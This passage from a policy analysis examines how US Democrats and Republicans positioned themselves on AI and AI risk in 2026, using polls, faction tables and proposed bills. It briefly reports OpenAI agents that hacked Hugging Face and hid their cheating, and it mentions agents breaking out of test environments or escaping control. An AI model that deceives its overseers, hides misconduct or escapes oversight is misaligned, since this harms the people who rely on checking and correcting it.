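De Sio and Weber's *Supplemental materials for “Issue yield”* give limits for *f* that help put these numbers on a scale. If 64 percent of the public supports a policy, at least a fifth of a party with 45 percent of the electorate must support it, because only 36 percent of the public does not. The yield in this example can range from about −0.88 to about 1.35. The Democrats are well above the middle of that range and the Republicans a little below it.

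The assumed party size, *p*, does not affect the gap of 0.61 between the parties' yields, because a smaller *p* raises both by the same amount. Sampling error is a bigger problem for the Republican yield, which changes by almost 0.03 for each point of Republican agreement. An error of three points could double that yield or reduce it to zero, but could not close the gap with the Democrats.

The same calculation for two other questions gives a different ranking. The row on human control assumes that exactly 80 percent of the public and of each party called it a high priority.

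| Opinion | Public | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats' yield | Republicans' yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Government should keep AI under human control | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Oppose new data centers in own area | 49% | 57% | 38% | 0.23 | −0.14 |

On these numbers, Republicans have little reason to campaign for a slowdown, but they have as much reason as Democrats to promise human control. In *Issue Yield*, a talk at Stanford, De Sio said the best issues for a party fall between position and valence issues, with wide public support and little controversy inside the party. Human control fits that description for both parties, so neither gains an advantage by raising it. Campaigning for a slowdown would give Democrats an advantage, although about a quarter of their voters did not think AI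 was moving too quickly.

Data centers have the lowest yields, partly because the Annenberg question let people say they were neutral. Yet the Democrats made data centers a prominent target in 2026. This mismatch may be explained by the index not measuring salience. The yield of 0.68 would be the same whether AI were every voter's first concern or their last. Someone who hears a data center's fans at night may choose a candidate on that alone, whereas someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may not think about it when voting.

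The index also leaves out whether voters would believe the party, and the policy's drawbacks. AP-NORC's question about pace did not mention China, lost investment or the donors a party might offend. Support for an actual pause would probably be lower, especially among Republicans, who in the same poll cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with other countries.

De Sio and Weber tested the index on the 2009 European elections by comparing voter surveys with party manifestos. Parties in different political systems tended to emphasize issues with a higher yield, so the index is a reasonable guide to what parties find attractive. But American parties differ from most of those in the study. Because each has close to half the electorate, they have less room to grow, and a policy needs support from a large majority to help them much.

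### Which party voters trust on AI

Several pollsters asked in 2026 which party would handle AI better. Newsmax reported on an NBC News poll from the spring, and Fox News published its own poll in April. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a poll by the New York Times and Siena. The table adds September polls by Rasmussen Reports and AP-NORC and an October poll by Navigator.

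| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | What the pollster asked | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 February to 3 March; 1,000 registered voters | Which party is better at handling AI | 19% | 20% | Neither 33%, about the same 24% |
| Fox News | 17 to 20 April; 1,001 registered voters | Which party would better handle AI | 51% | 46% | None reported |
| New York Times/Siena | Published 15 September; voters | Which party they trust more to handle AI | 40% | 42% | None reported |
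| Rasmussen Reports | 16, 17 and 20 September; 1,074 likely voters | Which party has the advantage on AI | "Significant advantage" | Behind | Figures for subscribers only |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September; 2,140 adults | Which party they trust to do a better job handling AI | 23% | 21% | Neither 39%, both equally nearly 20% |
| Navigator Research | 1 to 5 October; national sample | Whether they trust Democrats, or Trump and Republicans, on AI | 32% | 23% | Neither or unsure 44% |

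News organizations sponsored most of these polls, and NBC and Fox each hired a Republican and a Democratic firm to work together. Rasmussen pays for its own polls and sells subscriptions to the results. Navigator advises progressives on how to present their policies, so it has a stake in the results. Its question named Trump alongside the Republicans, which may have lowered their support among people who like the party better than the president.

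The polls differ less on which party is ahead than on how many people prefer either one. In the Fox poll, 97 percent picked a party. Only 39 percent did in the NBC poll, which let people answer "neither" or "about the same", and 44 percent did in AP-NORC's. Among those who picked a party, the Democrats' share was about 53 percent in the Fox poll, 49 percent in NBC's and 52 percent in AP-NORC's, so an extra option draws similar numbers of supporters from both parties.

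People fall back on party loyalty when a poll lets them choose only between the two parties. In the Fox poll, 84 percent of Republicans said that Republicans would handle AI better. When AP-NORC offered other answers, KSAT reported, only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party, and roughly three in ten said neither could be trusted. Much of the support in the Fox poll was therefore for the party in general, and would probably have appeared in a question about another unfamiliar technology.

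The same effect appears in ratings of the president. AP-NORC found that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31 percent approved, leaving almost nobody undecided. In Navigator's poll, 52 percent disapproved and 33 percent approved. People with no firm view account for more of Trump's apparent unpopularity on AI than of his support.

In the New York Times/Siena poll, the Democrats led by 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living, 7 on immigration and 10 on the deficit. They trailed only on AI, by a margin within the poll's margin of error, which is still a poor result for a party in a good year. The result on AI also varied widely by age, with Republicans trailing by 32 points among voters under 30 and leading by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

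In October, Navigator Research found that Democrats led Republicans by 9 points on whom people trust on AI. The previous December, 23 percent had trusted Democrats and 25 percent Republicans. The share who picked neither party fell from about half to 44 percent between the two polls. Two polls from one organization are weak evidence of a trend, especially as AP-NORC found the parties almost level a week before Navigator's October poll. If the change was real, it came as Democratic politicians were talking more about AI and Trump was attacking critics of AI.

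### Why neither party had a reputation

Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC poll, called the issue "up for grabs". In Navigator's October poll, 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26 percent on jobs and the economy and 20 percent on immigration.

It was hard to tell where either party stood on AI. Rothschild pointed out that Trump wanted to scale AI up as fast as possible while other Republicans were more cautious, and that Democrats called the subject urgent without agreeing on what to do. In September 2026, a voter looking for the Democratic position could have found a ban on superintelligence, a compromise with Republicans on testing, and a campaign against a local data center.

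Neither party had much of a record on AI for voters to judge. Egan traced issue ownership to years of laws and spending. In late 2025, few voters thought AI was among the Republicans' main concerns. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that Trump was letting the companies do whatever they wanted, but she did not expect Democrats to do better. She said they might "definitely tout it", but she would not believe either party until she saw some action. Her view suggests that a party could gain her trust on AI by passing a law, but not by giving more speeches.

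Most people also knew little about the industry. In Navigator's October poll, 65 percent were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83 percent with Dario Amodei, one of the main advocates of slower AI development. Voters who don't know who these men are probably don't know which party has sided with whom.

The trust questions were even harder to answer because "AI" covers several issues. In the April Fox poll, 63 percent of voters thought AI hurt people's privacy and 56 percent thought it hurt job creation, but more thought it helped the country's ability to compete with others than thought it hurt. A voter who cares about competing with China might trust Republicans on AI for the same reason that a voter afraid of losing control of AI distrusts them. None of the six polls asked which party would do more to prevent a catastrophe or keep AI under human control.

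The election did not settle which party voters trust on AI. Stagwell's *November Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,150 registered voters from 20 to 23 November. Stagwell, a marketing company, owns the Harris Poll, which conducts the survey with HarrisX and a Harvard research center. Voters trusted Democrats in Congress more than Trump and the Republicans on 13 of 14 issues, with a 20-point lead on affordability. Republicans led only on immigration, by 2 points. Stagwell's summary does not list all 14 issues. If AI was one of them, Democrats led on it, but that lead may only reflect their general popularity, since approval of their party had risen 7 points in a month and they led on almost every other issue.

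## The Democratic factions and what each wants

Democrats won Congress in November 2026 without an agreed position on AI. The party's left wants to stop the training of frontier models until a new department can regulate it. A smaller group of legislators wants the government to inspect frontier models and pause dangerous ones. Moderates want the investment that AI companies bring, with more conditions than Trump attaches. Several possible presidential candidates called for regulation in September 2026, but most don't clearly belong to any of these groups.

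*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) also describes incrementalists, who would start with the policies most people agree on, and many new members who have yet to choose a side. The table combines this account with *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which traces who pays for the different campaigns on AI.

| Group | Main demands | Outside support | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
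| The left: Sanders, Casar, Ansari, Ocasio-Cortez | Pause on frontier training, ban on superintelligence, halt to new data centers | Some employees of AI companies | AI risk, jobs and the power of technology companies |
| Frontier safety legislators: Trahan, Wiener, Rutinel | Independent evaluators, incident reports | Safety groups, including Public First | AI risk |
| Incrementalists | National disclosure rules, limits on addictive features | Varied | Transparency and children |
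| Moderates: Shapiro, Whitmer | Investment with conditions | Building trades unions | Jobs and competition with China |

### The left's two bills

The left first tried to slow AI by stopping data center construction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt new construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a pause to ensure "the safety of humanity". But *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* lists conditions for lifting the moratorium that have little to do with catastrophe, including limiting environmental damage, keeping electricity bills down, preventing job losses and sharing the AI companies' wealth. Some Democrats publicly dismissed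 the bill as "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) is much more clearly about AI risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would start immediately. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

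How long the pause lasted would depend on how quickly the new Department of Artificial Intelligence started working. A president would normally nominate its head and the Senate would vote on the nominee, so either could prolong the pause by doing nothing. Even a willing president would need time to staff the department, because the engineers it would want can earn far more at the companies it would regulate.

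After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

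Read strictly, the ban on precursors could cover existing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. The department would have to decide how much deception to tolerate.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their first summary included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That version might have permanently outlawed an AI system that did office work about as well as the people it replaced. The press release for the introduced bill, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

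Besides prison terms, the penalties could include a ten-year ban on working in the AI industry for some offenders, The Standard reports. Companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", a legal action that permanently dissolves the company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

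None of the bill's prominent backers is a Republican. Sanders is an independent, and Casar's co-sponsors in the House include the Democrats Ansari, Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna of California. Some employees of AI companies also support the bill. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the current path. Moderate Democrats who oppose the bill can cite the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on superintelligence. It praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and asked for a "more measured approach".

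Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, and the sponsors would use export controls to hold other countries back. But the American pause would begin even if neither was in place. Whether it made the world safer would depend partly on whether Chinese companies could catch up before it ended.

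Supporters of the ban stress different dangers. Sanders talks about systems that act on their own, and Casar about both rogue AI and AI in the wrong hands. Ocasio-Cortez wants strict safety standards, but she told her mailing list that "the biggest threat to humanity are the tech oligarchs themselves". Most of her case against the companies does not depend on AI risk. The left also has separate plans for workers. In August, Casar and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, proposed a bill to protect them from mass job losses.

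### Inspect first, pause if necessary

The Frontier Act would let frontier AI development continue under inspection. Trahan and Obernolte introduced it in the summer of 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress. After the election, Trahan wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the bill's safety and transparency requirements had once seemed the best Democrats could hope for and were now the minimum. She is updating the bill in three ways.

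Independent evaluators would get embedded access to the largest AI companies. They might see things that tests of a finished model miss, such as how the model behaved during training and what employees use it for before release. Developers would also have to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents. If an agent tried and failed to break out of a test environment, the government would hear about it before another agent succeeded.

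The third change would let the government order specific corrections or pause models when a developer failed to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. The original bill lets the government stop a company only when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The new condition seems easier to meet, because officials would not have to show that disaster was close.

The main difference is that the Sanders and Casar bill requires a company above the threshold to satisfy the department before it can proceed, while Trahan's lets it proceed until the government finds that it has failed to control a danger. Her approach avoids stopping harmless work, but it depends on evaluators noticing a problem in time and on officials being willing to act. The Sanders and Casar approach depends less on spotting each danger early, but it halts many systems that may be safe.

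Trahan's bill has one lead sponsor from each party, but it would keep both only if Obernolte accepted her changes. It also has a better chance of becoming law than a bill that creates a new department and freezes training, because Democrats need Republican votes to override a veto by Trump and few Republicans are likely to support those measures. In September, ten House members from both parties urged House leaders to fast-track pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

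In January two allies will join her in the House. Scott Wiener wrote California's main bills on frontier AI as a state senator. According to MeriTalk, Manny Rutinel of Colorado wants mandatory reporting of critical safety incidents, independent reviews before major releases and protection for whistleblowers. Gage lists both among the winners backed by Public First, a network with funding from Anthropic. Public First is the clearest example on AI risk of what Bawn and her co-authors call policy demanders, but it supports candidates in both parties, which suggests that it doesn't want AI risk to become the Democrats' issue.

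Even Trahan does not want to campaign only on AI risk. She writes that Americans expect more than the prevention of an "AI-induced disaster" and also want to know whether they will still have a job in five years and who is responsible when an AI agent hurts them.

### Newsom's change of direction

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a likely presidential candidate, has already had to decide whether to sign frontier AI bills. In 2024 the state legislature passed Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. California's attorney general could have sued violators.

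Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, because a small model used in a risky setting could do as much harm as a large one, and that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Other Democrats also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, whose House seat Wiener won in 2026, and Khanna, who was among eight House Democrats who had asked for the veto.

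A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the requirements for outside audits and a shutdown mechanism. The state can fine companies up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a business that spends hundreds of millions on training one model.

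In September 2026, a day after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, Newsom announced that he had signed two more bills to strengthen California's AI rules. He then issued an executive order to speed up two AI laws and explore further proposals, including a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, similar to a requirement he had vetoed two years earlier. He also asked Trump and Congress to adopt the state's rules or treat them as a minimum.

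Models had become far more capable by then, so Newsom could have sincerely changed his mind. His record still suggests that he prefers rules most of the industry can live with and moves further when the politics change. Trahan cites California as proof that regulation does not drive AI companies away, since many of the leading ones are still there. But SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when she wrote, and it requires little of companies, so California's experience is weak evidence of how they would respond to a power to pause their models.

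### Other possible presidential candidates

*Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) includes five Democrats among the leading potential candidates for 2028: Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez, Jon Ossoff, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg. Several other governors and members of Congress have also taken public positions on AI.

Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, is among the Democrats who have spoken most directly about AI risk. He told NBC in September that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity. He wants the federal government to regulate AI as it does nuclear power and aviation, and he wants a kill switch for rogue AI. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, also described AI as a threat to humanity and demanded action from the industry and Washington. He can point to his state's law, the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI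 companies.

Chris Murphy, a senator from Connecticut, accused the companies of racing to build a "death machine" but said regulation could let research continue. Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, has moved further than anyone else on this list. Two years after he opposed SB 1047, he called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing models without certification, and he then co-sponsored the superintelligence ban. As the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, he also wants Washington and Beijing to agree on basic inspections and safety standards. This would partly answer the objection that China would ignore an American pause.

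Others talk more about the economy. Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, published a plan with a trust fund that could pay to train workers whose jobs AI threatens. Wes Moore's plan in Maryland covers workers, children and public safety. Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" in his November victory speech. As vice president in 2023, Harris argued in London that existing harms, such as a faulty algorithm cutting off an older person's health care, also feel existential to the people they affect. Her argument includes AI risk alongside problems that voters can already see.

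These candidates had good reasons to speak up in September, when the warnings were on the news every day. Most of their statements leave out the hard choices, such as how dangerous a model must be before the government stops it. A candidate who calls for a kill switch has not said who would press it or whether it would work on a model with copies running in several countries.

### Investment and the unions

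Moderate governors have mostly treated AI as a source of investment. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* quotes Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who promised to "defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy" and praised Amazon's spending in his state. Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan called an OpenAI data center the largest economic project in her state's history. She expected it to create 2,500 union construction jobs, more than 450 permanent jobs on site, and another 1,500 in the surrounding community.

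Both made these remarks in late 2025, before data centers became a prominent target for their party. Business-friendly Democrats have since looked for milder versions of the left's proposals, according to Irwin and colleagues. They suggest replacing a construction halt with agreements in which the developer gives something back to the community, and pacing advanced AI development rather than banning it. A moderate could support the community agreements without having any policy on frontier models.

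Labor unions want different things depending on the work their members do. The Laborers' International Union, which represents construction workers, wants data centers built with union labor and enough new energy supply for the surrounding areas. The Teamsters want a human operator in every self-driving truck. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, supports that demand, while Shapiro's spokesperson declined to tell Axios whether the governor agreed. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors help fund Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants to make taking the AI industry's money a political liability.

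None of these demands concerns AI risk, and some conflict with measures to reduce it. A long freeze on frontier training would probably reduce demand for new data centers and the construction work the Laborers expect from them. The Teamsters would gain little from a freeze if existing models could already drive a truck. Unions matter in Democratic primaries, so a candidate who wants their help has good reason to talk about layoffs first.

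Many Democratic voters have the same worry. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, reports a Brookings Institution analysis of where people do work that AI could take over. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024. Bove concludes that Democrats could benefit from the backlash against AI but have the most to lose if voters turn on them over it.

### Looking for a message

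Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, set up a commission on AI and the innovation economy in December 2025. He chose Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee to lead it, with a mandate to consult companies and other groups during 2026. The commission did not give Democrats a common program for the midterms, and politicians kept writing their own plans.

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent on the midterms, began a second attempt to shape the AI agenda on 13 November. It will first spend $1.1 million on research into how to talk with voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, founded the group with Karthik Ganapathy. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, expects there could be more and worse AI incidents within a year, and wants the group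 to be ready to act.

The group announced the research as Democrats met in Denver for What's Next, a conference about their victory and the coming presidential campaign. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, said there that "we're watching the birth of a new political issue" and that voters of both parties want regulation. Flaherty said that voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead, though the autumn polls support this only weakly.

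Politicians can use message research to learn which words win votes, but not to settle whether Congress should pause frontier training. The research may also lead the party away from AI risk, because attacks on rich executives probably test well. Such attacks require no technical explanation and fit what Democrats already say about health insurers and oil companies. Gage places Tomorrow Together among the "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself.

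### Will the party unite or split?

Trump makes it easier for Democrats to unite, because they can present almost any regulation as a contrast with him. Their proposals also overlap. Trahan, Rutinel and Pritzker's Illinois all rely on independent checks of frontier models or companies. Khanna, Buttigieg and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan want a regulator or rules modeled on those for other dangerous industries. Even Sanders and Casar would allow frontier development to resume under supervision, as long as it did not lead to superintelligence.

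Trump's veto also makes it easier for Democrats to agree. A moderate can please activists at home by voting for a strict bill and count on the president to stop it before any company cancels an investment. Such votes would make the party look united, but they would be poor evidence of what it would do with a Democratic president, when a pause might actually begin.

Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split. Democrats won with candidates ranging from religious moderates to progressive firebrands, whose AI platforms ranged from privacy law to elaborate tax plans. In 2028 voters will judge whether they achieved anything. This will push members toward changes that people notice in their daily lives, but members will disagree about which changes those are. One party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

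Control of Congress will bring these disagreements into the open. When Democrats were in the minority, they could each introduce a bill and never see a vote. From January, their leaders have to decide which bills get hearings and floor time. Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won. If leaders refuse, the left can accuse them of protecting the industry. If they agree, Democrats from states with large AI investments will have to vote on it. The presidential primary will add to the strain because candidates need to distinguish themselves.

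Democrats will probably unite behind testing, incident reports and some form of federal oversight, and split over a compulsory pause. But independent checks also have Republican support, so they would do little to distinguish the Democrats. A pause would distinguish them much more clearly, but it is the proposal they are least likely to agree on.

### The five tests in December 2026

The Democrats have no platform commitment on AI risk, and their next regular platform is not due until 2028. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act identifies both the danger and a remedy, as a strong pledge would, but it represents only its sponsors' position. The primary will matter more than anything the party publishes before then. If Buttigieg or Khanna won the nomination after campaigning on what they said in September, the platform would probably cover AI risk in some detail.

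In speeches and advertising in 2026, the party concentrated on data centers and the industry's money. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that on the day Sanders introduced his bill, six weeks before the election, he complained that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". So the Senate's leading campaigner on AI risk did not think his own side was talking about it enough.

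Democrats have made more progress on earning voters' trust than on the other tests, if Navigator's figures are right. But voters who like a Democrat's position on electricity bills may not know what the party would do about an AI model that escaped human control.

Neither chamber has voted on the superintelligence ban, so the party has not yet had to vote together on the hardest question. An amendment adding a training pause to the Frontier Act would be a good test, because Shapiro's and Whitmer's allies in Congress would have to choose whether to support it.

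Democrats have given up little for AI risk so far. Newsom has signed laws that the companies in his state can afford to follow, and Khanna has risked some goodwill in Silicon Valley. Congressional leaders have not set aside another bill to make room for one on frontier models, and no governor has turned down a large AI investment because of what the models might do.

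## The Republican factions and what each wants

Republicans are about as divided over AI as Democrats, but their president, Donald Trump, has taken a side. He wants American companies to build advanced AI as fast as they can. Several well-known Republicans outside the White House want to restrain those companies, mostly to protect children, workers and household electricity bills. A smaller group in Congress wants federal rules on AI risk, but only light ones.

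| Group | Main demands | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| White House and technology allies: Trump, Sacks, Andreessen | Voluntary safety checks, one light national standard in place of state laws | Growth and competition with China |
| Populists and social conservatives: Hawley, Blackburn, DeSantis, Bannon | Protection for children and workers, limits on data centers, freedom for states to regulate | Families, faith and corporate power |
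| National-security conservatives: Mast and others | Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China | China's military and technology |
| Light-regulation legislators: Obernolte, Moran, Lawler | Incident reports, government tests, an emergency shutdown power | AI risk, without slowing innovation |

The groups overlap. Hawley talks mostly about workers and families, but the testing bill he wrote with Blumenthal also covers loss of control.

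### The case for speed

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for achieving "global AI dominance". The foreword calls AI a race that is "America's to win". The three officials who signed it included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, a possible presidential candidate in 2028.

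Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, wants much the same. Gage calls Andreessen's camp the Tech Right. Its members believe AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects the biggest companies from new competitors. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* links Andreessen to an idea of victory modeled on the internet, in which American technology spreads around the world and strengthens American influence without the government steering it.

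People who hold this view expect the country that leads in AI to gain wealth and military power, because AI has so many uses, including in factories, hospitals and intelligence analysis. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* warns that countries that fall behind will depend on foreign technology and be vulnerable to coercion. They argue that an American pause would not stop China, and if advanced AI is dangerous, they would rather Americans had it first. Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, said that people who were nervous about AI should be "exponentially more nervous about communist AI", according to NBC News Clone's *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*, a copy of an NBC report from late 2025.

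They also doubt that the government would regulate well. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, so safety rules could leave a few firms in control of the technology. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Brian Babin (2026), a Republican congressman from Texas, argues that winning the race depends on smart policy rather than government control. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, thinks regulation requires a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small.

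These arguments work best against a pause that only America observes. They are weaker against compulsory testing, because a month's inspection would only slightly reduce any American lead over China. They also focus mainly on which country has the technology, but an American model that escaped its developer's control would be as dangerous as a foreign one, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

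### Trump's voluntary approach

Trump has acted on AI safety, but only through voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

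In September, while AI executives were asking for a slower pace, Trump rejected guardrails. Axios reported at the time that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose an official definition within 60 days (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The White House justified the change by saying that today's systems do more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity".

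Whatever Trump intended, the new term makes the debate harder to follow. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence. If the government uses almost the same word for an ordinary chatbot, voters could easily think the bill would ban chatbots too.

On the same day, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four promises:

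- Each company will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

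These promises address AI risk, even though Trump calls warnings of an AI takeover a hoax. They would matter more if someone could enforce them, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up what Trump asked of the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord has no common government-appointed auditor or standard way of testing models, so a company could hire a lenient evaluator and still keep its word.

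### Populists and social conservatives

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objects to the race for superintelligence on religious as well as economic grounds. In a 2025 speech to national conservatives, he traced the race to transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to transcend the limits of the human body. He doubted that the American republic would survive that quest.

Most of Hawley's recent proposals concern data centers. In February 2026 he and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source so that other customers do not pay for it. In September he proposed ending some tax breaks for data centers. On 11 November he posted a list of things Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority. The list, reproduced in Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026),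 includes a "MORATORIUM on data centers" between defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gasoline tax.

No Republican senator had previously supported a national moratorium on data center construction. A spokesperson said it would last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise people's electricity rates, according to a Washington Examiner report copied in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Construction could then resume without any change in how companies train or test frontier models, so the moratorium is about electricity bills rather than AI risk. Townhall's writer objected that Republicans should defend economic growth even when it is unpopular, and saw the proposal as an attempt to win votes in the short term.

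Other Republicans prefer a milder approach. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill from Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and others that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data center costs (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Democrats and their allies held 47 seats at the time, so at least 26 Republicans voted to advance it.

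In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to data center approvals in September, while running for re-election. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a scam and said he would probably end it right after the vote. Abbott lost, and later in November Hawking (2026) reported in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that Texas had lifted the halt. The episode suggests that changing position late in a campaign may do little for either the voters or the politician.

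Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has been skeptical of AI for longer. In late 2025 he said it could undercut white-collar jobs and asked why governments should subsidize something that might cause people problems. He has since broken with Trump over regulation and called for stronger consumer protection and limits on data centers, according to a Reuters column published in French by Boursorama.

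Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the right, comes closer to addressing AI risk itself. He describes a struggle between populists and technology "broligarchs", but he has also said that nobody knows where AI will end up and that it may be the most dangerous thing the country is dealing with. In September 2026 he and Bernie Sanders both took part in the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI's dangers held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) found people there eager to take on AI "oligarchs" but no clear way to act. Bannon can put pressure on Republican candidates, but he holds no office and so cannot vote for a bill.

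### National-security conservatives

Some Republicans agree with Trump that America must stay ahead of China but think he is helping China catch up. Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and Nvidia, an American company, is the leading supplier. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for chip sales to China in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments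 to China.

The dispute grew in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal over his relationship with a woman American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and it did 11 days later. Members of both parties were already trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, and Huang's return helped their effort. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, supported adding the restrictions. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

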